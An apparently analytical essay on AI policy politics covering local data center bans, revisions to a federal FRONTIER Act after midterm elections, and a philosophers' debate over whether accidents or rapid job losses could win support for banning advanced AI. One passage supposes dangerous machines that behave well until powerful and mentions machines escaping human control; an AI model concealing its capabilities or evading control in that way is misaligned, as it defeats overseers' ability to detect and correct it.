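The votes also have many of the advantages the biologists had in 1974. A data center is a clear target for a ban, local governments have the power to impose one, and residents can easily picture the noise and the electricity bill. They can also keep using chatbots that run elsewhere. According to Governing, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, says a town with a ban is telling investors it is "closed for business". Losing the investment and tax revenue may seriously hurt a poor town. But developers can often build in another town, which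 limits how much these bans slow AI.

### Congress after the midterm elections

The elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and they now hold 30 governorships. In November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. The original version would have blocked states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. She also wants companies to disclose more about AI systems that help build new ones. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

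This revision followed both the July attack and the Democratic victory, so either could have prompted it. A stronger bill already exists and its political prospects have improved, which is the situation Kingdon describes. But the new Congress does not meet until January, and 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. If everyone voted, overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House.

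Legislators also disagree about who should be in charge of AI policy. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had left open the possibility of a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their authority. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills and respond to incidents.

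Growing attention to AI has also brought other causes into the debate. In March, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, released draft legislation that would require some AI providers to undergo audits for political bias. The draft also includes bills on children's online safety and unauthorized copies of people's voices, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Congress could pass much of this as AI regulation without addressing the risk of a machine escaping human control.

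### Accidents or job losses

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that accidents could persuade people to ban research on advanced AI. They argue that work to prevent small accidents may make people complacent and so increase the risk of a catastrophe. They suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also doubt that doing so would lead to a ban. Companies can describe a small accident as a technical fault and fix it, and a very large one may come too late. If dangerous machines behave well until they are powerful, there may be no early accident to prompt a ban.

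Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on job losses, which are hard to dismiss as a technical fault and which unions can organize workers around across borders. But the losses must come quickly. If AI replaces workers gradually, they expect governments to calm the workers with small concessions, and the workers to blame themselves for not learning new skills. In this version of the gradualness explanation, people notice the harm but never become a group.

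It leads them to the uncomfortable suggestion that people worried about AI should perhaps support faster automation for now and oppose policies that soften its effects. They consider this less wrong than allowing accidents, because society generally accepts that firms may replace workers with machines. They admit that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. They also think the plan, which they have published in a journal, might fail if the public found out that some of its supporters were speeding up the job losses while others organized the people who lost their jobs.

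The events of 2026 support part of their objection to relying on accidents. The attack on Hugging Face was serious enough to make news around the world and mild enough to leave time to respond. The companies paused and promised better safeguards, and the president signed a voluntary accord. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne could reply that one accident is rarely enough, as DeLeo and colleagues also report about disasters in general.

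The evidence that job losses would build support for limits on AI development is no better so far. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, campaign messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction, and young union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo how afraid they were for their careers. But when Newsweek's editor asked Mamo what policy would help, he mentioned training and possible rules on layoffs caused by AI. A worker who finds a new job or has her lost wages replaced may have no further reason to care whether a laboratory trains a more powerful model.
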